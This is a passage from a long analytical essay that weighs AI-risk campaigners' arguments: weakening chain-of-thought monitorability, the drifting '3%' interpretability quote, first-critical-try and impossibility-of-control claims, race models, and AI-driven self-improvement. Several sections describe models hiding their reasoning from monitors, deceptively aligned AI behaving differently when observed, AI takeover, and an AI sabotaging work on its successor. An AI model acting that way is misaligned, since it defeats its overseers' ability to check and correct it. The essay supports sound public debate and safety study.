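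*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, recommended the method as promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. Later results support the warning. On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from testing models before release. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

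One of those properties is a model's need to write things down. According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that would take at most about six minutes.

The testers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test measures how well models can do this when told to, and doesn't show how often they would conceal anything unprompted.

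Researchers at OpenAI, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had reached a similar conclusion in November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do more reasoning without writing it down as they get better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models produced can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call their measurements of unwritten reasoning and control imperfect proxies, but still expect the written reasoning of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

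Monitoring can still be useful. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. A monitor can therefore watch what an AI does without reading its reasoning, but it can then catch a plan only after the AI has started to carry it out. Written reasoning was the one place where people without special tools could look for a bad plan beforehand, and as it becomes less reliable, the premise about opacity gets stronger.

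### How "maybe 3%" lost its "maybe"

Campaigners often quantify the premise with a number from a podcast that Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil wealth, released on 26 June 2024. The interviewer asked Amodei whether interpretability would solve the problem that nobody knows how advanced models work. Amodei wouldn't say "solve". According to the podcast's transcript, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), he said they were at the beginning, then continued with the sentence in the first row below.

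| Source | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | June 2024 | "Maybe we now like understand 3% of how they work" |
| García Martínez | 2025 | The same sentence, with the podcast named |
| Lord Goldsmith | 8 January 2026 | "Maybe we … understand 3%" |
| Lord Clement-Jones | 29 January 2026 | Amodei "admits that we understand only 3%" |
| Cheat sheet | 2026 | "Creators understand ~3%" |

The last row is from *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, an undated page of prompts for campaigners that mentions an event in February 2026. The page is from the same website as Torres's handout and draws on ControlAI's lessons, but ControlAI didn't publish it. The table is in date order, which doesn't prove that each speaker took the figure from the one above.

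ControlAI's own guide kept the hedge. Goldsmith kept "maybe" but cut "now", which had shown that Amodei was describing progress as of a particular month. Clement-Jones dropped "maybe", added "only", and applied the figure to "current systems" 19 months after Amodei gave it. The cheat sheet omits the speaker and the date, and replaces "maybe" with "~", which makes Amodei's guess look like a rough measurement.

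He didn't explain the guess. In his later essay he estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and the 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet are 3% of a billion, though that may be a coincidence. In any case, knowing 3% of the words in a language doesn't mean understanding 3% of what people say in it. Amodei made much the same point in the podcast when he said researchers still didn't understand how the features interact to produce a model's behaviour.

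The missing hedge does little harm to the argument, because a dangerous goal could go unnoticed in the unexplained part of a network whether that part was 97% or 70%. But citing a number may lead people to treat understanding as a quantity that will rise until the danger is over. If a company announced next year that it understood 40% of its model, a campaigner who had relied on the 3% would seem to have a weaker case, although nobody would know whether the 40% included the model's goals. Torres's handout avoids this problem with "No one fully understands how these systems work", which is true and won't need updating soon.

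### "Just program it safe"

AI companies don't deny that their systems are opaque. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that they say people needn't fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. Doctors, for example, used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and passengers trust pilots whose brains nobody can read. Even ControlAI's comparison of AI to an organism may not help the activists' case, since farmers who sow wheat reliably get wheat.

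Opacity means that a bad goal could go unnoticed, but it doesn't make one more likely to arise. The chance that an AI has an undetected bad goal is the chance that it has one, multiplied by the chance that its developers then miss it. Suppose opacity raises the chance of missing it from 10% to 90%. If one AI in a hundred has a bad goal, the overall risk rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. If half of them do, it rises from 5% to 45%. The risk becomes nine times as high in both cases, but whether it is small or large depends on how likely an AI is to have a bad goal.

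The anaesthetic is reassuring because it has a long record and no reason to behave differently when observed, but a deceptively aligned AI would have such a reason. The companies' answer therefore works fairly well unless training tends to produce such AIs, in which case it fails. Amodei adds that opacity deprives both sides of evidence. He says that because nobody can catch a model thinking power-hungry thoughts, people are left with theoretical arguments that some find compelling and others find laughable.

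In the full argument, inner alignment is the reason to expect bad goals. The short version often uses "grown, not built" instead. ControlAI goes straight from comparing AI to an organism to saying that there is no reliable way to set an AI's goals precisely. The cheat sheet offers "AI is grown, not programmed" as the reply to "Just program it safe", and adds the 3% figure and the words "black boxes".

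The slogan is a fair substitute when answering that objection. García Martínez found that four in five of the parliamentarians she met, or slightly more, were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Such people are likely to assume that an AI does what it does because a programmer told it to. If that were true, better instructions would be enough to make it safe. The slogan corrects this assumption in five words, and the people who build these systems agree with the slogan. Explaining mesa-optimizers would take up much of a 45-minute briefing and correct a mistake that few listeners had made.

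People who accept that AI is grown may reasonably suggest growing it better, as breeders have done with dogs. The Bishop of Hereford, for example, wanted a moratorium only until virtues such as wisdom and love "can be woven into machines". This is the "train it better" objection again, and answering it requires the point about inner alignment that the slogan replaced.

Lord Strasburger made a related mistake in the same debate. He defined misaligned systems as ones "whose goals have been changed" so that they no longer fit humanity's interests, as though they had started out with good ones. In the full argument, training itself can produce the wrong goals without anyone changing them. García Martínez's explanation of the slogan would not have corrected him, because it mentions only that developers don't program an AI's capabilities, and not that its goals also come from training.

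## "Nobody knows how to control it": an open problem or an impossible one

Developers can't reliably train the intended goal into an AI, and they can't yet look inside it to check which goal it has. Campaigners often sum this up by saying that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Literally, that describes only what researchers know today. But some people who say it mean that today's methods will fail on a superintelligence and nobody will get a second try, and others mean that no method could ever work.

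The difference matters because each claim supports a different policy.

| Claim | Who makes it | Their words | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a method yet | PauseAI, on its flyer | "currently an unsolved research problem" | A pause until someone finds one |
| Nobody has a method yet | ControlAI | "no reliable way" | A pause until someone finds one |
| Today's methods will fail on a superintelligence, and the first failure is final | MIRI | "on the first critical try" | A halt until researchers have more than good test results |
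| No method can exist | Stop AI | "impossible to solve" | A permanent ban |

### An unsolved problem

PauseAI's wording is the easiest to defend, since people inside AI companies agree with it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as a document for Anthropic staff. It also describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". These claims can both be true if the unsolved problem is aligning much more capable systems.

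But an unsolved problem may still be solvable. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* treats the danger that AI will defeat humanity as real and large, but rejects the inference from "We haven't figured out how to align an AI" to "we're doomed". Researchers might find a method in time, or developers might succeed without fully knowing why. PauseAI doesn't make that inference on its flyer. It argues that ignoring the warnings would be reckless when nobody has a serious plan, and that argument requires only that the problem is unsolved.

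A pause that lasts until someone solves the problem needs a way to tell when that has happened. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that it ever could happen. He argues that people disagree about what they want and change their minds, partly under the influence of AI, and that harmless work can become dangerous later. In one of his examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, and then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related binding. He criticises MIRI for writing as if someone could solve alignment once and for all. But a pause could end when developers can show that an AI won't kill or overpower everyone. It wouldn't have to wait until people agree on all human values, because hardly anybody disputes this much narrower aim.

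ControlAI starts with the modest claim that there is "no reliable way" to set an AI's goals precisely, then moves towards a stronger one, arguing that nobody can win the race because "no one can control superintelligent AIs". This could mean that nobody can control them yet or that nobody ever will. ControlAI's page supports only the first reading, which is enough for its argument about the race if the winner builds superintelligence before anyone finds a way to control it.

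### When the first failure is final

MIRI goes further than PauseAI's flyer, but it doesn't claim that control is impossible. It expects that people could in principle build a safe superintelligence, perhaps after several generations of research. It worries that a method tested only on weak systems would have to work the first time on a strong one.

A method that works on weak AI systems can fail on stronger ones for reasons that never came up before. The main technique for making chatbots behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that human raters like. MIRI argues that it fails once the AI proposes plans too complicated for the raters to judge. It compares this kind of training to using the threat of a whip to teach a tiger not to eat you. The tiger hasn't come to care whether you live, and a slightly cleverer tiger would realise that killing you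 removes the threat.

Such a failure could also be final, because it might kill the people who would have fixed it, or the AI might stop them. MIRI's argument needs both claims, because if methods carried over from weak systems to strong ones, one try would be enough, and if failures were survivable, developers could learn from them. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. The first sip is a critical try, because someone who swallowed a deadly poison could not learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real thing.

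The main question is therefore whether weak AIs are similar enough to strong ones for practice on the weak ones to help. MIRI thinks they aren't, because a weak AI never has a real chance to seize power. MIRI can imagine a theory that would use an AI's behavior in training to predict what it would do with that chance. But it says researchers are nowhere near such a theory and could test it under real conditions only once.

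Carlsmith dates the first critical try to the moment when an AI could take over if it chose to. People might not notice that moment, and it might not be the last, since each more powerful AI would be another test. If each test had an independent 5% chance of ending in disaster, a disaster would be more likely than not after 14 tests.

Carlsmith also thinks people might avoid the moment altogether by making sure that no single AI is ever strong enough to take over. But they would probably need other AIs for protection, for instance to defend computers against a superintelligent hacker, and those AIs together might be strong enough to take over if they cooperated. Even if the AIs didn't cooperate, a war could give many of them the same opportunity to grab power, and people could lose control to all of them within a short time. He thinks it would be even more worrying if power grabs spread over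 a long period could add up to the same result, but that this would be easier to prevent because people would have more time to notice and correct each one.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* gives a more direct answer, arguing that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can learn to catch and correct a misaligned model, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is for early AGI systems, where MIRI's argument is weakest because a failure might well be survivable. The plan offers less protection once an AI can outwit the people checking it.

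*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, another reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but says Yudkowsky's argument can't justify putting the chance above 98%. That seems right. If nobody knows how much we can learn about strong systems from weak ones, we can't be nearly certain that it's too little.

Activists keep only pieces of this argument. PauseAI prints a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the top of its flyer: "If we pursue our current approach, then we will eventually lose control." Russell predicts failure here, but not that it would be final or that tests might miss it beforehand. ControlAI writes that today's AIs are too weak to cause a catastrophe but that "the danger scales with them". A reader might conclude that accidents will worsen gradually, leaving everyone time to react. MIRI fears instead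 that the tests could look fine until it is too late.

StopAI keeps the claim that failure would be irreversible. It writes in its proposal that "there is no turning off a superintelligence", and it puts the point of no return where AI becomes better than the best human experts at inventing new AI. It doesn't mention that good results from weak systems could be misleading.

Yudkowsky concluded in TIME in March 2023, "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first learning about the risk, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI, a reaction he found saner than most of what he had been hearing. If that reaction is common, campaigners may not need the first-try argument to persuade people. They need it when someone replies that engineers will fix the problems as they appear, which is how most technologies became safe.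 They could then answer briefly that a method tested on weak AI has to work the first time on an AI strong enough to stop anyone from correcting it.

### StopAI and "safe forever"

In its proposal, Stop AI rests its demand for a permanent ban on an argument with two premises:

1. No experiment can show that a smarter-than-human AI will stay safe forever.
2. Nobody should build such an AI without proof that it will stay safe forever.

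It concludes that nobody should ever build one.

The first premise is true, because every experiment ends. If an AI behaves safely for 1,000 days, and every day carries the same risk, testers can be 95% confident that the daily chance of disaster is below about 0.3%. To be equally confident that the risk over a century is below 1%, they would need about 30,000 years of testing without a failure. They could save time by testing many copies at once, but this would work only if the copies failed independently and behaved in tests as they would outside. Experiments alone therefore can't meet even this standard, which is much weaker than "forever".

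But engineers also calculate how a design will behave from what they know about its parts, as well as running experiments. StopAI's premise doesn't rule out someone doing the same for AI one day, so it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable.

Applied consistently, the second premise's standard rules out refusing to build AGI as well as building it. No experiment can show that a bridge, a vaccine or a power station will stay safe forever, or that a world without AGI will. People in that world might die in a pandemic that an AI could have helped to stop.

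Stop AI replies that extinction is a special case. In a press release of 16 April, the group argued that because extinction is an "irrecoverable disaster", developers bear the burden of proving "absolute safety" (Stop AI, 2025). People can build a better bridge after one collapses, but nobody survives extinction. This is a good reason for a very strict standard, and even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average.

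The possibility of an irreversible mistake doesn't justify demanding absolute safety. Carlsmith imagines a small science experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody would learn from the mistake, but that hardly matters if the evidence makes such an eruption extremely unlikely. StopAI therefore has to show that AI is reasonably likely to cause extinction, not just that it could. The premises about goals, opacity and power are meant to show this, but the demand that AI be "safe forever" seemed to make them unnecessary. With those premises, StopAI would have a strong case against building superintelligence with today's methods, but not for banning it permanently.

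The proposal also calls for a new federal agency whose members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve", because StopAI thinks anyone else would fail to enforce the ban. Such an agency would be badly placed to recognize a solution if someone found one.

StopAI has become less absolute in public. In October 2024 it put the chance of extinction above 99%. One reader of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post by the organiser Remmelt Ellen, respected the protest but wished the group would drop the figure. The reader thought even StopAI's natural supporters in PauseAI would have to disown it. By the following April, StopAI's press release had replaced the figure with a survey in which AI researchers put the chance at 19%, and Stop AI (2025) used the 19% figure again in July. By January 2026, the group had pinned a statement on Bluesky citing experts and company heads who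 admit that superintelligence "could" end all human life. It is unclear whether the criticism caused the change.

### The references nobody cites

The proposal may once have contained a longer argument. According to a note at the end, StopAI wrote it on 29 August 2024 and edited it on 2 February 2025. The citation numbers in the text jump from 31 to 61, but the reference list still has more than two dozen entries between those numbers. They include a page on interpretability, Wikipedia's articles on instrumental convergence, the three-body problem and chaos theory, and two references to the same page of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

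The most likely explanation is that the drafters cut a technical passage and forgot to cut its references. No earlier version is known, so this is an inference. They might also have copied the list from another document.

If there was such a passage, the references give some idea of its contents. The three-body problem, predicting how three objects will move under each other's gravity, is a classic case of chaos, which a critic of *The Compendium* also raised. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that even atomic-scale uncertainty can grow until it makes a forecast useless, and that no amount of intelligence removes it. The drafters may have reasoned that if nobody can predict how three planets will move, nobody can guarantee what a superintelligence will do. But control doesn't always require prediction, since a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without forecasting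 the weather.

The reference to instrumental convergence is more interesting, because a passage on it could have given a reason to expect that an AGI would come to want something that leads to extinction. The present text warns that this might happen but gives no such reason, and StopAI needs one to treat AI differently from the experiment near the volcano.

### Roman Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

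The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a fuller case for impossibility. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down one of his podcast interviews into premises. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence permanently would take a "perpetual safety machine", which is as impossible to build as a perpetual motion machine. The AI's makers would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keep it that way for a hundred years or more while the AI learned, rewrote itself and dealt with hostile people. Nobody has ever managed that with complex software. He adds that a mistake could cause extinction, so people couldn't recover from it as they can from a mistake in cybersecurity.

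Yampolskiy also doubts that mathematics can help. Formal verification, proving that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it. A self-modifying AI could also keep part of its code elsewhere, where a proof about the original program wouldn't cover it.

The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading because physics rules out every perpetual motion machine, while Yampolskiy's premises rule out only a guarantee that an AI will stay safe. Under those premises, an AI could still stay safe by luck. Avoiding extinction also doesn't require "zero bugs", since most bugs wouldn't kill everyone.

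His point about time is better, because small risks add up. With a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, humanity would have a 37% chance of avoiding one for a century. But the total depends on whether the risk falls. If it started at 10% and halved every year, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 81%. Yampolskiy expects AI to become harder to control as it improves, and if he is right, the risk won't fall like that. That depends on how safety research progresses, which we can't learn from the comparison with perpetual motion.

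Yampolskiy himself allows for some chance that AI can be controlled. Tamlyn Hunt cites his work in a Scientific American opinion article, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, and writes that "there is no solution" to the control problem. But Yampolskiy told Hunt that research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought an increase from one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more realistic.

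Hunt had turned "no guarantee" into "no solution", although the case for stopping hardly depends on the stronger phrase, since a 98% chance of failure is a very good reason not to build something. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, told Hunt that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", only good enough and not good enough. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but Leike didn't say how good would be good enough, only that it depended on how the technology developed.

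Computer scientists have proved some results that sound like what Yampolskiy needs. Suppose a checker could correctly tell, for any program, whether it would ever cause harm. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, causes harm if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "harmful". The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Großmann cites several theorems of this general kind, including one showing that, for sufficiently powerful systems, no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm.

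These theorems are about all possible programs, but nobody has to check every program. One that prints a single word and stops is easy to verify, and developers could in principle use only designs that they know how to check. Großmann concedes that his results cover the worst case and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. In practice, though, developers grow huge networks that they can't read, so they can't yet use this exception.

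### Machines that need a different planet

Ellen and the philosopher Forrest Landry make a separate argument that control is impossible, which doesn't depend on an AI's goals. They define AGI as machinery that can do every job needed to keep itself going. As it replaces its parts, the new parts and the code they run differ slightly from the old. Versions that are better at getting themselves maintained and copied become more common. Over time, the machinery therefore reshapes its surroundings to suit its needs, which include temperatures and chemicals that would kill people.

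Any control system would have to track all these effects on the world and correct the dangerous ones. Ellen argues that no control system could do this well enough, because it would have to be simpler than the machinery it controlled. If he is right, even a well-meaning AI would eventually kill everyone.

One reader of his post objected that failures happen in chip factories too, but they don't build up until everyone inside is dead, because people and automated systems notice and correct them. Ellen answered that factories are also fairly safe because they need people. If too many workers died, the others would leave, and a modern chip factory depends on suppliers all over the world. Machinery that could run without people would lack that restraint, leaving only its control systems to keep it safe.

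This is a good reason to worry about a fully automated economy. But it shows only that one safeguard would disappear, and the remaining one might still work. Evolution also needs variation, and an AI that wanted to keep its code unchanged could slow evolution a great deal by comparing each copy with the original and rejecting any that differed. The reader also mentioned a similar argument by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who suggests countermeasures such as designing AIs' motives carefully and limiting what they can do. If these have a reasonable chance of working, nobody can be 99% sure of extinction.

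Readers had raised other objections to Ellen's earlier post, *The Control Problem*. One suggested that the machines needn't stay on Earth, and Ellen replied that an invasive species in Australia doesn't decide to leave either. That is fair if nobody controls the machines, but the dispute is partly about whether an AI could keep control of its own parts. Another commenter agreed that containing an increasingly intelligent AI would probably go badly, but was interested in alignment instead. An aligned AI would use its own intelligence to look for dangerous side effects, so the controller would not have to be much simpler than what it controlled.

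Much of the debate was about whether the argument deserved a hearing. A critic quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had read some of Landry's work and thought scientists would "probably consider this writing to be crankery". Ellen complained that Christiano had misunderstood one statement and then dismissed the whole project. He also denied having claimed a mathematical proof, and said Landry was working with the researcher Anders Sandberg to put the argument into mathematical form. The critic expected the result to be a sound theorem with premises too strong to reveal much about real AI, and thought the same of most of the impossibility proofs Yampolskiy has collected.

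Christiano's opinion doesn't refute Landry's argument. But few people can check the argument, because Landry bases it on his own philosophy, which he sets out in a 517-page book. That is a reason not to base a public campaign on the argument.

Ellen compares the result he hopes for with the CAP theorem, which shows that a database spread over many computers can't always give consistent answers, always respond, and keep working when the connections between the computers fail. Engineers resisted the theorem but eventually accepted it, and they kept building databases by choosing which kind of failure to live with. Ellen would choose not to build AGI, because he believes building it would kill everything on the planet. A theorem about the limits of control wouldn't establish that unless someone also showed that every imperfect form of control ends in extinction.

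### Bridges, drugs and aircraft

ControlAI asks for proof of safety in a more modest way. In her guide for campaigners, García Martínez sets out the argument formally:

- P1: AI is comparable to other high-risk industries.
- P2: Those industries have to meet strict safety standards.
- C: AI should therefore have to meet strict safety standards too.

She gives lawmakers three examples. The builders of a bridge must prove that it can bear several times the heaviest load they expect. A drug company must test a new medicine in several phases. An aircraft manufacturer must test every component and get the plane certified before it carries passengers. García Martínez points out that an opponent has to argue either that AI is too different or that the existing standards are excessive. She also warns that the conversation can easily turn into one about bridges.

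Unlike StopAI's standard, these standards are ones people actually meet. A bridge must bear several times the expected load, not every possible load forever. The comparison also works well for the burden of proof. In all three industries, the maker has to show that the product is safe before the public uses it, and outsiders check the evidence. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, makes the same demand of AI companies.

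The comparison with other industries works less well on how to prove safety. Engineers can calculate what a bridge will bear because they know how steel behaves, but nobody can do the same for a large neural network. Drugs are a closer match, because regulators can approve a medicine based on its trials even if nobody fully understands how it works. But a drug trial starts with a few volunteers, and if the drug harms them, everyone else is still safe. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and airlines repair their other planes. If MIRI is right about the first critical try, superintelligence has no equivalent of the small trial or the repair. That makes a strict standard more important, but it also means regulators can't simply copy one from another industry.

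Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objected on similar grounds to a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. StopAI starts from much the same thought but concludes that nobody should build it. ControlAI could answer that developers should make their case in stages. They would test weaker systems, explain why the results should hold for the next system, and get permission to continue only if the explanation withstood scrutiny.

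That answer would commit ControlAI to letting developers continue if they ever succeeded. García Martínez's argument supports strict standards, but it supports the prohibition ControlAI wants only if we also assume that no developer could meet those standards today. But if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, requiring proof amounts to a permanent ban. The notes for a 2026 interview with him, The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*, list "Permanent ban rather than a pause" among the topics.

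## The race between companies, and AI that improves itself

People who accept that nobody can yet control a superintelligence often ask why the companies don't wait. The reason given in the full argument is race dynamics, in which a company that waits will lose to one that doesn't. Researchers have modeled this premise mathematically, and the campaigns have turned it into three different stories about the companies.

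### How a race makes careful teams careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's care is the chance that its AI turns out safe, so a winner that chose 0.7 would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

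A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds safe AI, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. Neither knows its own skill or its rival's, and any skill between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If both take full precautions, there is no danger, and each has a 50% chance of building a safe AI first. If only one team lowers its care to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its chance of winning safely is 0.9 times that, or about 54%, so it benefits from taking less care.

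The other team has the same reason to cut, so they undercut each other until both reach 0.5. If one team then dropped to 0.4, it would win more often, but its chance of winning safely would fall from 25% to about 24%. They therefore stop at 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's chance of winning safely is now half what it would have been if both had stayed careful.

With *n* teams, enmity *e*, and skill ranging from 0 to *µ*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Five teams with the same skill range and enmity as before would have an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would lower that to 60%, and would make the race between two teams safe. A larger *µ* also helps, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting.

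The teams' knowledge of one another matters too. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% |

Knowing where each team stands makes the race more dangerous, because it gives a team that is behind a reason to take risks and a leader with a close rival a reason to hurry. This is an argument against companies publishing their progress. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also undermine trust, and rivals could hardly agree to a pause without some way to check on each other.

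More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than caution. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and skill ranging up to 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that any team can be completely safe if it gives up enough speed, which contradicts the premises about training and control. If the highest level of care anyone could reach were 0.1, a single company with no rivals would still cause a disaster nine times out of ten. The race explains why companies might skip precautions they know how to take, but it doesn't show that those precautions would be enough.

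### Three stories about the companies

PauseAI writes that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic "want to develop AI safely" but don't know how, and that various incentives force them to keep racing. This is close to the model, in which nobody needs to be wicked or foolish for everyone to end up worse off than if they had all held back. If this account is right, the companies have a coordination problem that one company can't solve by stopping alone. A rule that binds them all at once, such as the worldwide pause PauseAI proposes, could solve it, and the companies should in principle welcome such a rule.

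"Forced" slightly understates how much choice the companies have, though. A firm that stopped would lose money, staff and influence, but it doesn't have to race quietly. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that a chief executive caught in such a race should go to the president, the United Nations and every newspaper that would listen, and beg for help in stopping everyone.

Leahy and his co-authors call the companies "ideologically motivated" on the home page of *The Compendium*. He divides the people behind the race into five overlapping groups. Utopists believe they can use AGI to create a wonderful world, provided they get there first. Big technology companies want power, accelerationists think new technology is always good, and a few zealots would be glad to see AI replace humanity. Opportunists follow the money and were working on blockchain before AI. Leahy argues that economic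 motives alone can't explain the race, because the business case for AGI made little sense before the recent excitement.

Critics outside the extinction-risk camp also look to ideology. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, a research institute that opposes the pursuit of AGI, introduces a paper on the beliefs that made AGI such a dominant goal. Beliefs probably explain how the race began better than profit does, but they are less needed to explain why it continues, now that Anthropic has held the largest public share offering ever.

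If ideology drives the companies, removing competition won't be enough to stop them, because some of their leaders would want to build AGI even without rivals. Governments would have to enforce a ban against people trying to evade it. Leahy therefore distrusts voluntary commitments and compares the companies to tobacco firms that called for more studies to delay regulation.

Yet he also says that most bad things happen for systemic reasons. People who worry enough about AGI to refuse to build it leave the companies, so those who remain tend to worry less. The model combines both explanations and represents motives as enmity, *e*. A leader who is convinced that only his own company can be trusted with AGI has a high *e*. In the example with two teams, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

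ControlAI tells the third story, in which nobody can win because "whoever 'wins' simply hands control to the AI itself". A government that believed this would have no reason to build superintelligence first, and strong reasons to ban it at home and press other countries to do the same. The line seems well chosen for security officials. According to Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human, some of them privately discuss how to get AGI first, not how to avoid the risks.

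This story depends on the premise that nobody can control a superintelligence. Suppose an official thinks that whoever builds one has a 20% chance of controlling it, and that a rival country will certainly build one if his own does not. The chance of disaster is then 80% whether or not his country races, but if it stays out, the rival gets any benefit, and if it races, his country might get it. He will therefore want to race, even though he agrees with ControlAI that catastrophe is the most likely result. To change his mind, ControlAI would have to convince him either that the chance of control is practically zero or that the rival would stop too.

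### From a thought experiment to a protest sign

A race between companies becomes more dangerous if they can speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, this idea of I. J. Good's later became central to Yudkowsky's work at MIRI. It explained how AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had time to react.

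Self-improving AI also makes a small lead matter more. A company that is one month behind has about 84% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every four months, but about 6% if it doubles every week. When progress is that fast, spending a month on safety tests sets a company back much further.

PauseAI's page on extinction risk mentions self-improvement only as an example of a goal an AI might have. PauseAI warns that superintelligence may take "many years or just a few months" to build, but doesn't explain how it could come so quickly, though self-improvement would be one reason. ControlAI's page includes the idea only in a quotation from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, whose scenario has companies automating AI research in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of the year.

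Stop AI gave self-improvement much more weight. Its proposal justified destroying every model at the level of GPT-4 by arguing that a system able to learn tasks nobody programmed it for "could in principle" automate AI research. GPT-4 itself never came close to doing that. Stop AI also cited evidence that AI already matched the median human expert on AI research tasks and that OpenAI's o3 was the world's 175th best programmer, and concluded that self-improvement could start "any moment now". But programming contests use problems that somebody has already solved, whereas a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth trying.

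In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude produced more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. According to Fortune (2026), they added that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company estimated Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research and development.

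Writing eight times as much code speeds up research by much less than eight times. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains the difference: the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If coding takes 40% of a research project and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.5 times faster. The Decoder notes that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

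Humans also still choose what to do next in research, but AI is catching up there too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% the following April. Humans may do worst at difficult points, so the result might not hold for a whole project.

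Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some observers remained doubtful. The business professor Ethan Mollick saw some marketing in Anthropic's account, but also a lot of sincere belief. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a company in that position gains from seeming close to a breakthrough. But it also reported that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two, which is a modest claim. AI does a large and growing share of the work of building its successors, though it does not yet build them alone.

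The legal scholar Peter Salib raises a different objection in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), arguing that an AI might not want to improve itself if it couldn't be sure of its successor's goals. He warns that worrying about insignificant dangers could lead people to overlook more significant ones. His argument counts against the older story in which a machine decides by itself to become smarter. It counts less against what companies are doing now, because Claude works on its successors when Anthropic assigns it the task. If Salib is right about what AIs would want, the danger may be that an AI with its own goals does this work badly on purpose.

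On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, some protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters specifically called for a ban on self-improving AI (KQED, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, 2026; Pho, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, 2026). Police arrested four people for blocking the front doors, including StopAI co-founder Guido Reichstadter.

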